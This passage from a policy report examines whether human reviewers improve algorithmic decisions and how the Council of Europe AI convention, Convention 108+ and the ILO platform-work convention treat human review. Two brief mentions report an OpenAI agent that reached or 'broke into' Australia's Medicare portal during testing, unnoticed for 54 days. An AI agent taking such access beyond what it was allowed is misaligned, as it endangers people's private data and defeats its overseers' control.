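Without software, the professionals did no better than random selection, and the software's recommendations barely changed that. The software's lead may be inflated, however. The conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, acknowledges that the researchers did not test the software on a separate set of people, so it might do less well with new applicants.

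The experiment was mainly about discrimination. Without software, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The generic software moved their choices towards men and further against Italians. The team's accounts differ on how far choices shifted towards men. The conference paper describes a new bias against women, while the detailed results in the 2025 report describe a weaker bias against men overall, with a bias against women among male professionals. The fair software made choices between men and women more even, but German professionals who used it were still biased against Italians.

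The professionals ignored most of the advice, but the biased advice still influenced them. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed more algorithm aversion (a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement) than automation bias. Still, overseers followed the generic software more often when it agreed with their own preferences, and they overrode the fair software partly to favour applicants they already preferred.

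The researchers had warned everyone in the generic group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate. The warning had no visible effect. The group followed the software as readily as others followed the fair version, and rated it just as fair. This is discouraging for laws that rely on making overseers aware of a bias, although the warning concerned discrimination and not automation bias. How much the professionals said they relied on the software also did not predict how often they followed it, so an inspector could not learn much by asking them.

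In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

The experiment simplified recruiting and lending by having professionals choose between two applicants on six listed characteristics. In practice, recruiters meet applicants and lenders can ask for payslips. The experiment also varied only the software, so it cannot show whether more time, training or feedback would have improved the professionals' choices.

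### When a person improves on the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), one of two meta-analyses by these researchers, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Researchers usually call a *g* of 0.5 a medium effect.

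"When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful", a 2024 meta-analysis, found that people working with AI did better on average than people working alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64). But the combination did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to the human-in-the-loop arrangement that many oversight rules describe.

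The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made things worse (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
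| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People corrected many of the AI's mistakes in the bird task but lowered its accuracy by four percentage points in the hotel review task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, unlike people who are bad at it. If this hypothesis is correct, overseers help most when they know the subject better than the AI does, which will become less common as AI improves.

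Most of those experiments predate today's language models. A preprint by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each step.

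In the newer analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, and people gained more from AI that explained its output. The 2024 analysis had found no significant effect from explanations. The team treats the new links as leads for further experiments because the studies differed in many other ways.

Neither analysis provides much evidence about people who supervise AI agents. *AutoAnalysis* includes only experiments that also measured how well a person did the task alone. That can't be measured for someone watching hundreds of agents at once, because nobody could do all the agents' work alone. Such a supervisor may also have no single decision to approve. OpenAI's agent reached the Medicare portal through a series of steps, and the company's staff took 54 days to find out. Although experiments on loan files and bird photographs give little reason to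 expect a supervisor to do better, they did not test this kind of supervision.

### How a careful reviewer can add errors

A reviewer who catches many mistakes can still increase the total number of errors by overturning correct decisions. In an invented example, software makes 10,000 benefit decisions and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer checks them all, catches 30% of the errors (60), and wrongly overturns 3% of the correct decisions (294). The number of wrong decisions rises from 200 to 434.

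The reviewer corrects 60 of the 200 errors but wrongly changes 3% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 294 new errors. The office ends up with 434 wrong decisions, more than twice as many as before. The reviewer still handles 97% of the correct decisions properly and would probably look conscientious to a manager.

Correct decisions outnumber errors by 49 to 1, so the reviewer reduces total errors only if they are more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. This reviewer is only 10 times as likely. If better software cut the errors from 200 to 100, the reviewer would have to be more than 99 times as likely.

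| Arrangement | Original errors left | New errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Reviewer as described | 140 | 294 | 434 |
| Reviewer catches 90% of errors | 20 | 294 | 314 |
| Reviewer wrongly overturns only 0.5% | 140 | 49 | 189 |
| Two independent reviewers must both agree to overturn | 182 | 9 | 191 |
| Reviewer sees only 500 doubtful cases, which contain 100 of the errors | 170 | 12 | 182 |

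Catching more errors would not be enough to make this review worthwhile, because even a reviewer who caught all 200 would introduce 294 new ones. Review would reduce the total number of errors if the reviewer overturned fewer than about 0.6% of correct decisions, or saw only a smaller set of cases in which errors are common. Appeals can provide such a set if people with wrongful refusals are more likely to appeal than others. Having the same reviewer check every decision would also reduce the total if the software made more than about 909 errors in 10,000.

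The totals count all errors as equally bad, which a government might reasonably reject. Suppose the software's errors are all wrongful refusals and the reviewer's are all payments to people who do not qualify. The reviewer then prevents 60 wrongful refusals but makes 294 mistaken payments. This is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is at least 4.9 times as bad as a mistaken payment, which it may well be for someone who cannot work. An agreement that calls for "effective" oversight without specifying which errors matter most leaves each office to decide.

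### Oversight as cover for bad systems

Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions based "solely" on automation, 14 emphasized that officials must keep their discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He argues that the evidence gives little reason to believe people can provide the oversight these policies call for.

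Green concludes from this that oversight rules help to legitimise flawed algorithms and give a false sense of security. For example, a welfare ministry might want to buy scoring software that critics consider unreliable. An oversight rule allows the ministry to reply that an official will check every score, instead of having to defend the software. If the official cannot catch the errors, this fixes nothing, but both the ministry and the vendor can blame the official when something goes wrong.

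Green's argument that oversight rules do harm depends on what governments would do without them. If a ministry would not buy bad software without an oversight rule, Green is right. But the ministry might buy the software anyway and automate everything, in which case even weak oversight could be an improvement. What ministries would do probably varies by country, and the experiments cannot settle it.

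*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes operators who take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, though in Elish's use the operator's blame protects the technology. The Observer applied the idea to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France flight and the safety driver in an Uber car.

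A caseworker with thirty seconds per file would be the welfare office's "crumple zone", Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. If a newspaper reported on a warehouse worker whose claim was refused, the ministry would find the caseworker's name on the refusal, and an inquiry would ask why the caseworker did not read the medical report. It might not ask who set the quota of files. Elish's evidence comes from a handful of famous accidents, so it shows that blame can shift this way but not how often it does. Still, any treaty that requires a named person to oversee each decision creates someone to blame, and its drafters should be careful about what they expect of that person.

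### What error rates leave out

Defenders of oversight can reply that it has purposes other than accuracy. *Better Together*, an article on oversight in the AI Act, connects it to accountability, empathy and the right not to suffer discrimination. Someone who loses an income may want another person to hear their case and give reasons, even if software makes fewer mistakes. On this view, a hearing respects the person's dignity whether or not it changes the result.

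People also need a way to contest decisions. A claimant can tell a reviewer something that was never in the file, such as that a job listed there ended a year ago. The experiments mostly gave people and machines the same information, so they could not measure this advantage. In its case study of credit lending, the Berlin research institute HIIG finds human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also believed that they could judge individual situations better than software. Their choices did not support this belief, but they had no chance to speak to applicants.

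These are good reasons to keep people involved, and they weaken the case for judging oversight by error counts alone, but they don't justify rushed reviews. Oversight needs largely the same conditions to be respectful as it does to be accurate. A claimant gets little dignity from a hearing with an official who has no power to change the decision, and an official who never read the file cannot honestly give reasons for it.

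Many overseers do not work under those conditions. Green told the Financial Times that they are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*. Defenders can fairly say that this criticism applies to underfunded oversight and is no reason to reject the idea itself. More time, training and authority could help, but governments should have to show that these improve oversight in each setting, since the experienced professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study did no better than chance.

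### What a treaty would have to specify

A treaty clause such as "a human shall oversee the system" would permit every failure described above. A useful text would first have to define the overseer's job, because catching wrongful refusals, spotting a fault that affects a whole district and hearing an upset claimant call for different people and different information.

An agreement would have to ensure that overseers have enough time, evidence and authority, for example by capping the number of files each person handles. Overseers also need to find out later which of their decisions were right. The EU Policy Lab, in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, and clearer guidance on when to override. To avoid the problem Elish describes, in which people are blamed for failures they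 had little control over, the agreement could hold the organisation liable unless it can prove that the overseer had the time, information and power to prevent the mistake.

The most important clause would require tests of the person and the software together. An office could slip files with known answers into the normal workload and record how many errors its reviewers catch and how many correct decisions they overturn. This need not be expensive, since 1,000 correct test files would be enough to distinguish the reviewer in the invented example, who would overturn about 30, from one at the break-even point, who would overturn about six. Green would go further and require agencies to produce evidence that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and then to get public approval. A treaty could adopt the first requirement by barring the use of a system until its overseers pass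 the test.

Test results would also make oversight easier for other governments to check, because they could compare two error rates with an agreed limit. A government could improve its results by choosing easy test files or telling its reviewers which files were tests, so the parties would have to agree on who writes the files and who keeps the answers.

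## The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the first binding international treaty devoted to AI. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, including all 27 EU countries, but it is separate from the EU. Its Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, and the first governments signed it in Vilnius on 5 September. The convention requires "oversight" of AI but does not specify who should oversee what, with how much time or to what standard. It is not yet in force because too few states have ratified it.

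### How human review left the text

The Council considered a framework convention from early on. In December 2020 an expert committee published a feasibility study that compared it with an ordinary convention. An ordinary convention would have imposed concrete duties and given people rights, while a framework convention would set out broad principles and let each state decide how to apply them. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists the three advantages claimed for a framework: it would avoid detailed duties that might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and it would avoid rigid rules that might obstruct innovation.

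Negotiations ran from 2022 to March 2024. Eleven governments from outside the Council took part: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States, Uruguay and the Holy See. The EU also took part. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers, but the group that drafted the text met privately, and the governments' positions remain secret.

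The first two published drafts, from June 2022 and February 2023, covered both public and private bodies. They gave people affected by AI systems the right to obtain human review, see the relevant records and know that they were dealing with a machine. The July 2023 draft dropped all of these rights and the direct coverage of private bodies, and the final text did not restore them. Some critics say that the United States and other outside governments diluted the safeguards, but as Stoyanova points out, any one government's influence is difficult to document while the negotiating record is closed.

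Human review remains in the explanatory report, a commentary that the Council published with the treaty. The report suggests that when a system makes or substantially informs a decision affecting human rights, the safeguards should include review by a person, before or after the decision. But the report says it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. A government that offered no human review could therefore argue that it had not broken the treaty, and its critics would have to show that its other safeguards were ineffective without such review.

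### The warehouse worker's claim

If the convention were in force and the warehouse worker's country had ratified it, all the convention's principles would apply to the welfare office's scoring software, because the office is a public authority. They would apply even if a contractor ran the software.

The worker would first have to show that a human right was at stake, because the convention creates no new ones. This should not be hard in most countries. The explanatory report lists welfare benefits among the uses of AI that could lead to violations, and states that have ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognise a right to social security. The United States signed that covenant but never ratified it, so an American claimant would probably have to rely on another right, such as protection from discrimination.

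Article 7 requires states to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. According to the explanatory report, this means that AI should not reduce people to "mere data points", which is roughly the worker's complaint. But the article doesn't prohibit any particular practice, so it would mainly help the worker's lawyer argue for a generous reading of the other articles.

Article 8 requires states to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risk. The worker could ask which factors the software took into account, since the explanatory report gives a list of factors as an example of transparency. The office might reply that the list is a trade secret, as SCHUFA did, and according to the report, states must balance transparency against such secrets. The article is even vaguer about oversight. A government could comply by having caseworkers read every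 file, but could also argue that a yearly audit of the software was enough.

Article 14, on remedies, is the most useful to the worker. The state must document AI systems that could significantly affect human rights and, "where appropriate and applicable", inform the people affected. They must receive enough information to contest any decision that the system made or "substantially informed". Article 14 is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. It would still apply if a caseworker had spent thirty seconds approving the refusal.

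The worker must also have an effective way to complain to an authority and, where "relevant and appropriate", enough information to contest the use of the software itself. The worker could then challenge whether the office should score disabled people with software at all. However, the article's opening words require states to provide these remedies only to the extent that their international obligations require them, and in a way consistent with their own legal systems.

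Article 15 protects procedures that the law already guarantees. If benefit claimants have a right to a hearing, the office cannot take it away by automating refusals. Article 15 adds little if they have no such right under national or international law. States must also "seek to ensure" that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. That would help someone who applied through a chatbot, but probably not the worker, who only received a letter.

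Article 16 applies before anyone makes a claim. It requires states to have measures to identify and reduce the risks of AI systems, monitor them and, where appropriate, test systems before their first use. A government could rely on this article to test caseworkers and software together, but it does not have to. The article also requires states to assess whether they need a moratorium or ban on uses that they consider incompatible with human rights. A government that considered banning the scoring of disabled people and decided against it would have met this requirement.

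The worker could therefore demand enough information to challenge the refusal and an authority to hear the complaint, but could not clearly demand that a person decide or re-examine the claim. Brazil's data protection law has had the same gap since 2019.

### Private companies

If a bank used software to refuse the worker a loan, how the convention applied would depend on a declaration by the worker's government. Article 3 obliges states to address the risks from private companies but lets them choose how. A state can apply the convention's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures", which, according to the explanatory report, may include voluntary ones. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

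The EU, Norway and Ukraine have made declarations so far, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Norway will apply the principles to companies, the EU will apply them through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. Norwegian bank customers could therefore expect roughly the same protection as benefits claimants. Ukraine might pass an equally strict law or settle for an industry code. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart, because a state that applies the principles to companies still has to write its own rules.

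Companies build and run many of the systems that make decisions about people, so how the convention treats them matters a lot. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the convention's exemption of most private-sector activity to limit its effectiveness. "Exemption" slightly overstates this, since every party must do something about private companies, but a voluntary code can satisfy that duty, which makes it close to an exemption.

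The EU's declaration has its own weakness, because it relies on the AI Act, which the EU can change by itself. The EU ratified the convention in May 2026 and postponed the Act's rules on human oversight two months later. This broke no promise to the other signatories, because the convention was not in force, but it shows how much a party can change its own rules after joining.

### Security, defence and research

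The convention does not cover national defence, because the Council of Europe's founding statute keeps defence out of the organisation's work. States also do not have to apply the convention to AI that protects their national security, though they must still respect human rights law and their own democratic institutions when they use such AI.

The convention still covers ordinary policing. It would apply if police used face-matching software to find a burglar, but it might not if an intelligence agency used the same software to find a spy. Governments have an incentive to describe borderline cases as matters of national security.

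Research on unreleased systems is exempt too, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exemption might have covered the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. As far as anyone knows, the agent reached no patient records, but a lawyer could argue that giving it access to the live internet put people's privacy at risk.

Article 25 also requires parties to exchange information, "as appropriate", about significant risks to human rights from AI, including risks that arise in research and in private companies. This is fairly close to the duty to warn that Australia needed, although it sets no deadline and applies only between governments. It would have made no difference in June 2026, because the United States had signed the convention but not ratified it, and Australia, which helped negotiate it, had not signed.

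### Who would check

Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet as a Conference of the Parties. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the convention to public bodies and companies. The Conference can recommend how to interpret the text, consider amendments and help settle disputes between governments. It cannot fine states or hear complaints from individuals.

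Most of the checking would happen within each country. Each party must have at least one independent body with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. A country with a strong data protection authority could give it this job. If a government underfunded the body, the other parties could raise the matter at the Conference of the Parties, but they could not force the government to increase the funding.

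In the two-state game, the reports would raise the chance of detection, *q*, but the convention itself sets no penalty, *F*. Even *q* may stay low, because it is hard to prove that a state has broken such general duties. According to the explanatory report, existing laws, guidance and even measures with no legal force can be enough to comply, so a state could ratify without changing anything. Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties relying on transparency and oversight mechanisms did no better than others.

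Governments could still face a penalty from the European Court of Human Rights, which can rule against any of the Council's 46 members under an older treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights. Stoyanova argues that the AI convention's principles can help shape human rights standards. If the Court used them to interpret the older treaty in a case about automated benefits decisions, a government could lose and have to pay compensation. This seems the most plausible way for the AI convention to gain some force, but it is speculative, and it would not apply to Canada, Japan or the United States.

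### One ratification out of five

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. By 23 October 2026 it had one, from the EU. The table is based on the Dutch Treaty Database.

| Group | Eligible to sign | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Council of Europe members outside the EU | 19 | 15 | 0 |
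| EU member states, in their own names | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Other states that took part in the negotiations | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **58** | **21** | **1** |

The Council of Europe gives the same totals. It also counts all G7 members among the signatories, which is true only if the EU's signature covers France, Germany and Italy.

The European Parliament approved the EU's accession by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian legal news report. CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* reports that the EU then ratified on 15 May 2026, during a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states.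 Four more parties must ratify, including three member states. EU countries have left signing to the EU, so those three will almost certainly come from the Council's 19 other members.

The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts with the fifth ratification. If four states had ratified it on 24 October 2026, it would have taken effect on 1 February 2027, so it cannot bind anyone before then.

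Some web pages nevertheless report that the convention entered into force in 2025. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) announced that the convention had enough ratifications and would take effect on 1 November 2025. It listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the ratifying countries, but the United Kingdom and Norway had only signed, and France had not signed in its own name.

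Only the Council's members, the EU and the states that took part in the negotiations may sign the convention. Other countries can join only after it enters into force, and only if every party agrees to invite them. These include China and India, whose prime minister has called for a global compact on AI. The Holy See could sign at any time but has not done so, despite Pope Leo's encyclical.

### Why governments sign and then wait

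Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, describes the convention as "expressive hard law", according to a September 2026 article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. It is hard law in form because it is a treaty, not a code of ethics. But none of its institutions exist yet, so governments have so far used it mainly to express support for human rights in AI. Signing improves their reputation immediately, and the text is flexible enough that it requires no immediate domestic changes.

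Poirier and Hoffman offered a similar explanation of why repressive governments sign human rights treaties. Most signatories of the AI convention are democracies, and their motives may well be more sincere. Signing also gives them a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

One of the main reasons Portfolio gives for the slow ratification is ordinary procedure, since governments may need a vote in parliament, consultation between ministries and changes to national law. North Macedonia, for instance, signed on 8 May 2026 but still had to review its legislation before it could ratify, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. The EU could move faster because it already had the AI Act.

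The other reason is political. Once the convention is in force, the Conference of the Parties will interpret it, and its interpretations could gradually become expectations that limit what governments can do at home. Many governments now treat AI as a matter of industrial policy and national security, and they may not want to accept such limits before their competitors do.

Procedure probably explains more of the delay so far than Jimoh's account does. The Conference's recommendations would not be binding, so they are a weak reason to stay out. The delay is also not unusual. The Council's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which also needed five ratifications, three of them from member states, took about two years and seven months to enter into force, and it had 76 parties by early 2025. The AI convention would reach the same length of delay in April 2027. If it is still waiting in 2028 or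 2029, Jimoh's account will look much stronger.

The United States signed the convention under President Biden, when the State Department praised it for defining a baseline in international law. The Trump administration has since rejected centralised international control of AI, so US ratification looks unlikely for now.

### Whether a loose treaty can be tightened

Defenders of the convention can argue that it was right to start with broad principles, because more states will join a flexible treaty and they can strengthen it once they have experience of it. When North Macedonia signed, its justice minister welcomed the flexibility as crucial for putting the convention into practice. Hoxtell also thinks the flexible, technology-neutral principles make the convention more robust. A rule about thirty-second approvals might soon be out of date if AI agents replaced the caseworkers' screens,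 but a principle of oversight would still apply.

The convention can still be tightened. According to its preamble, further treaties on specific issues are expected, and the Conference can consider additions and amendments. States can change their declarations on private companies at any time, and those that start with a lighter approach are expected to develop it over time, according to the explanatory report.

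The convention is difficult to tighten because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. A single government could therefore block a right to human review. An additional protocol would avoid this veto, but it would bind only the states that joined it. States can also weaken their declarations as easily as strengthen them, and any party can leave the convention at about three months' notice. Governments that already want stricter rules are thus the most likely to tighten their commitments, and they could pass those rules at home without a treaty.

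### The right in Convention 108+

The Council of Europe has also drafted a more precise right. Its 1981 data protection treaty, Convention 108, has been in force since 1985 and has 55 parties, nine of them from outside the Council. In 2018 the Council adopted a protocol to modernise the treaty, and the updated version is called Convention 108+.

Under Article 9 of Convention 108+, people have a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing without having their views taken into account. They can also ask for the reasoning behind the processing. If software alone refused the warehouse worker's claim, the worker could insist that the office consider their account of the injury. The right applies to banks as well as welfare offices, so it would not depend on a government's declaration about private companies.

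It covers only decisions based "solely" on automation, the same loophole as in the GDPR. The AI convention's wording, "substantially informed", would be harder to get around. States can also authorise fully automated decisions by law if they provide suitable safeguards. Still, someone has to listen to the worker before the decision can stand, which is more than the AI convention clearly requires.

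Ratification of the protocol has also been slow. It originally needed the consent of every party to Convention 108. Since October 2023, it has needed only 38 ratifications to take effect among the states that have ratified it, but in early 2025, more than six years after it opened for signature, it had only a little over 30. The AI convention's threshold of five is much easier to reach, but it means the convention could take effect with only the EU and four other parties.

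## The labour treaty that gives platform workers human review

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that writes labour treaties, adopted Convention No. 193 on people who get their work through apps. It requires states to give these workers a review with "appropriate human involvement" when software closes their account or withholds their pay. Neither this treaty nor the Council of Europe's AI convention is in force yet. The AI convention covers far more people, but its drafters removed a right to human review, and it lets states rely on voluntary measures for companies. A state that ratifies the labour treaty must impose duties on the companies that run the apps.

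### Work managed by an app

Platform companies use algorithms to assign tasks, set pay, evaluate performance and fire workers, according to The Straits Times' *World's first gig economy treaty adopted at UN labour organisation*. They usually classify the workers as independent contractors, which often frees the companies from rules on minimum wages, safety and social security. The World Bank estimated that between 154 and 435 million people did such work in 2023, according to WageIndicator's *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide*, though news stories tend to quote only the higher figure.

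Valerio De Stefano, a labour law professor in Toronto, points out that a courier whose account is closed loses not only income but also accumulated ratings, access to clients and much of the value of anything bought for the job. His paper *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) gives the most detailed legal reading of the treaty so far. He assisted the workers' side in the negotiations and wrote a model convention for the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), so he is not a neutral observer.

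### The vote in Geneva

Delegates to the ILO's annual conference adopted the treaty by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) and EPLO (2026), an international public law organisation whose ambassador attended the adoption. Each of the ILO's 187 member states may send two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate, who vote separately. Mondaq's *ILO Adopts A Convention Governing Platform Workers* gives 38 abstentions, which is probably a slip, and wrongly reports the eight opposing votes as eight countries.

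Only two governments, the United States and New Zealand, voted against the treaty, according to *New Zealand woefully out of step with new global standard* (2026), a statement by New Zealand's trade union federation, NZCTU. If each cast both of its votes, they account for four of the eight votes against, and the rest came from employers' or workers' delegates. The US representative, Lorenzo Riboni, urged "extreme caution" about prescriptive binding rules in fast-changing parts of the economy. He also argued that independent contractors control their own work, a claim many platform workers dispute.

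Fourteen governments abstained, including Australia, Canada, India, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to Bot Populi, an online magazine on technology and social justice. Australia's position is uncertain, because HRD's *Gig workers win landmark global labour protections in ILO treaty* lists it among the supporters. The Indian opposition politician Shashi Tharoor called his country's abstention "a national disgrace" and said that India's employers and workers had both voted in favour, according to Mint's *‘Whole world agreed on protecting gig workers’*. A government survey counted 12 million gig workers in India in the 2025 financial year.

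The ILO had planned to adopt the convention together with a Recommendation, a non-binding text explaining how to apply it. The conference ran out of time to debate the Recommendation, which remains pending, as The Logical Indian reports. Some law-firm summaries wrongly describe it as adopted. The draft Recommendation contained several transparency provisions that the convention lacks, so governments now have little guidance on what platforms should disclose.

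### Articles 13 to 15

The rules on software are in three articles of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026). Under Article 13, states must require platforms to tell workers, before they start, that automated systems monitor or evaluate their work or generate decisions about it, and how far these systems affect working conditions or access to work. Workers' representatives and organisations are entitled to the same information.

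Article 14 requires states to take "appropriate measures" to ensure that platforms use automated systems responsibly and in line with fundamental rights at work. Under ILO law, these rights include freedom of association, collective bargaining, safe working conditions and freedom from discrimination. A system that gave fewer jobs to union organisers would conflict with them.

Article 15 applies once an automated system has generated a decision. On request, and "without unreasonable delay", the worker must have access to two things:

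| | Written explanation | Review |
|---|---|---|
| **Which decisions** | Significant decisions that harm working arrangements and access to work | Withheld pay, suspension or deactivation of an account, termination |
| **Qualification** | None beyond "significant" | "As appropriate" |

A second paragraph requires states to ensure that platforms have "appropriate human involvement" when they provide either of these. The convention does not define the phrase, so a platform could read it as a trained person reconsidering each case, or as a manager overseeing an automated appeals system without reviewing any cases.

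### A courier loses an account

Suppose a self-employed courier works in a country that has ratified the convention. The app closes the courier's account for "suspected fraud" and withholds €240 in earnings because the courier marked three meals as delivered while the phone's recorded location was a kilometre from the customers' homes. The courier had delivered all three, but the phone's location is unreliable among tall buildings.

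Under the treaty, the state must require the platform to tell the courier in advance that software tracks deliveries and could affect access to work. It is less clear whether the platform must also disclose that it treats a location mismatch as a sign of fraud.

The courier can now demand a written explanation. De Stefano thinks it should give the main reasons and the factors that materially influenced the decision, including any fraud indicators. Without the location detail, the courier would not know to send the messages in which customers thanked them for the food. The platform may object that revealing its fraud checks would help cheats. It can also cite Article 24, which obliges states to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information.

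Both the closed account and the withheld €240 qualify for a review. Article 16 also gives workers the right to request access to their personal data, presumably including the location records, and to have it corrected. If the review fails, Article 21 requires the state to provide easy access to a fair way of settling disputes and to effective remedies. Article 17 prohibits deactivation on discriminatory or "otherwise unlawful" grounds. De Stefano interprets "unlawful" to cover arbitrary or groundless closures, but a national court might limit it to breaches of a specific law.

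The convention does not specify when the review must take place, which may matter most to the courier. If the courier earns €80 a day and the review takes ten days, the courier loses €800 even if the platform then admits its mistake. Article 15 does not require the platform to keep the account open during the review or to make up the loss. A state could provide for compensation under Article 21, but the text does not mention it.

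This review happens only after the harm. Suppose that a platform wrongly closes 100 accounts in a month, 50 of the workers ask for a review, and reviewers recognise the mistake in 30 cases. Seventy workers lose their accounts permanently, and the other 30 lose income while they wait. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further by requiring a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account. A person would then decide all 100 cases, but someone who approved each closure in thirty seconds would not prevent many of the mistakes.

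De Stefano partly answers this problem by reading Article 14 as a principle of "decent work by design", under which platforms must build respect for labour rights into their systems from the start. A platform that followed this principle might test its fraud software in districts with poor satellite reception before letting it close accounts. But Article 14 requires no particular test, so the courier could not easily show that the platform had skipped one.

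### Ratification and supervision

The convention enters into force twelve months after two states have ratified it, and for each later state twelve months after its own ratification. No ratifications have been reported, so it will probably not bind any state before late 2027. Two ratifications is the standard threshold for ILO conventions, while the AI convention requires five. The ILO's constitution requires all member governments, even those that voted against a new convention, to submit it to their parliament or another competent authority, normally within a year, which can decline to ratify it.

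Leaving the convention is harder than joining it. A state can give notice of withdrawal only once the convention has been in force for ten years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. If the state does not give notice within a year of becoming eligible, it is bound for another ten years. By contrast, a party to the AI convention can leave at about three months' notice.

States that ratify the convention come under the ILO's supervisory system. They report regularly on how they apply it, a committee of independent legal experts examines the reports, and unions and employers can submit comments. An individual courier cannot complain to the ILO, but a union can file a formal complaint that a government has failed to apply a convention it ratified. The Nation's *ILO adopts first global labour standard for gig workers, riders* explains that governments can also file complaints against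 one another, which may lead to an investigation.

The ILO cannot fine a government or a platform. Its conference can recommend action against a state that ignores an investigation, as it did in 2000 over forced labour in Myanmar, but it has rarely done so. In the two-state game, unions should raise the chance of detection, *q*, because their members see which accounts platforms close and how the appeals turn out. The penalty, *F*, is mostly embarrassment. Hoffman and colleagues found that complaint procedures in other treaties were not associated with better results, which is a reason for caution here.

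Penalties are more likely to come from national courts. According to The Nation, workers may be able to sue platforms directly once a country has put the convention into its own law. The courier's best chance of getting the €800 would then be to sue in a local court.

### Disclosure and trade secrets

Critics mostly accept that the convention is an advance but object to how much it leaves governments to decide. Bot Populi criticises Article 13 for not specifying what platforms must disclose. Platforms need not reveal what their software is meant to achieve, which categories of data it uses, or what part people play in supposedly automated decisions. A platform might therefore comply with one sentence in its terms and conditions: "We use automated systems that may affect the orders you receive."

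Article 24's duty to protect commercially sensitive information could weaken disclosure further. De Stefano argues that the article cannot serve as a "blanket shield" against requests for information that workers or inspectors need, and that participants in the negotiations, including Mexico's government, made this clear. But the article sets no limit, so platforms and unions will probably argue about it in court.

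Bot Populi suggests that governments could avoid much of this dispute by making platforms publish totals, such as how many accounts they close, how often reviewers reverse the software's decisions, and whether some groups of workers fare worse. Platforms could do this without disclosing their code. If reviewers upheld 4,990 of 5,000 closures, an inspector would have good reason to ask how they worked, though the figure alone would not prove that they were careless.

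### Who must review, and which decisions

The most important disagreement is over what "appropriate human involvement" requires. Bot Populi warns that the convention does not require substantive human review, and that governments could accept procedures in which people approve the software's decisions without examining them. De Stefano reads the phrase as requiring a person who can assess the decision, consider the worker's explanation, examine the facts and reverse the outcome. In his view, a second program that used the same data and logic would not provide a real review.

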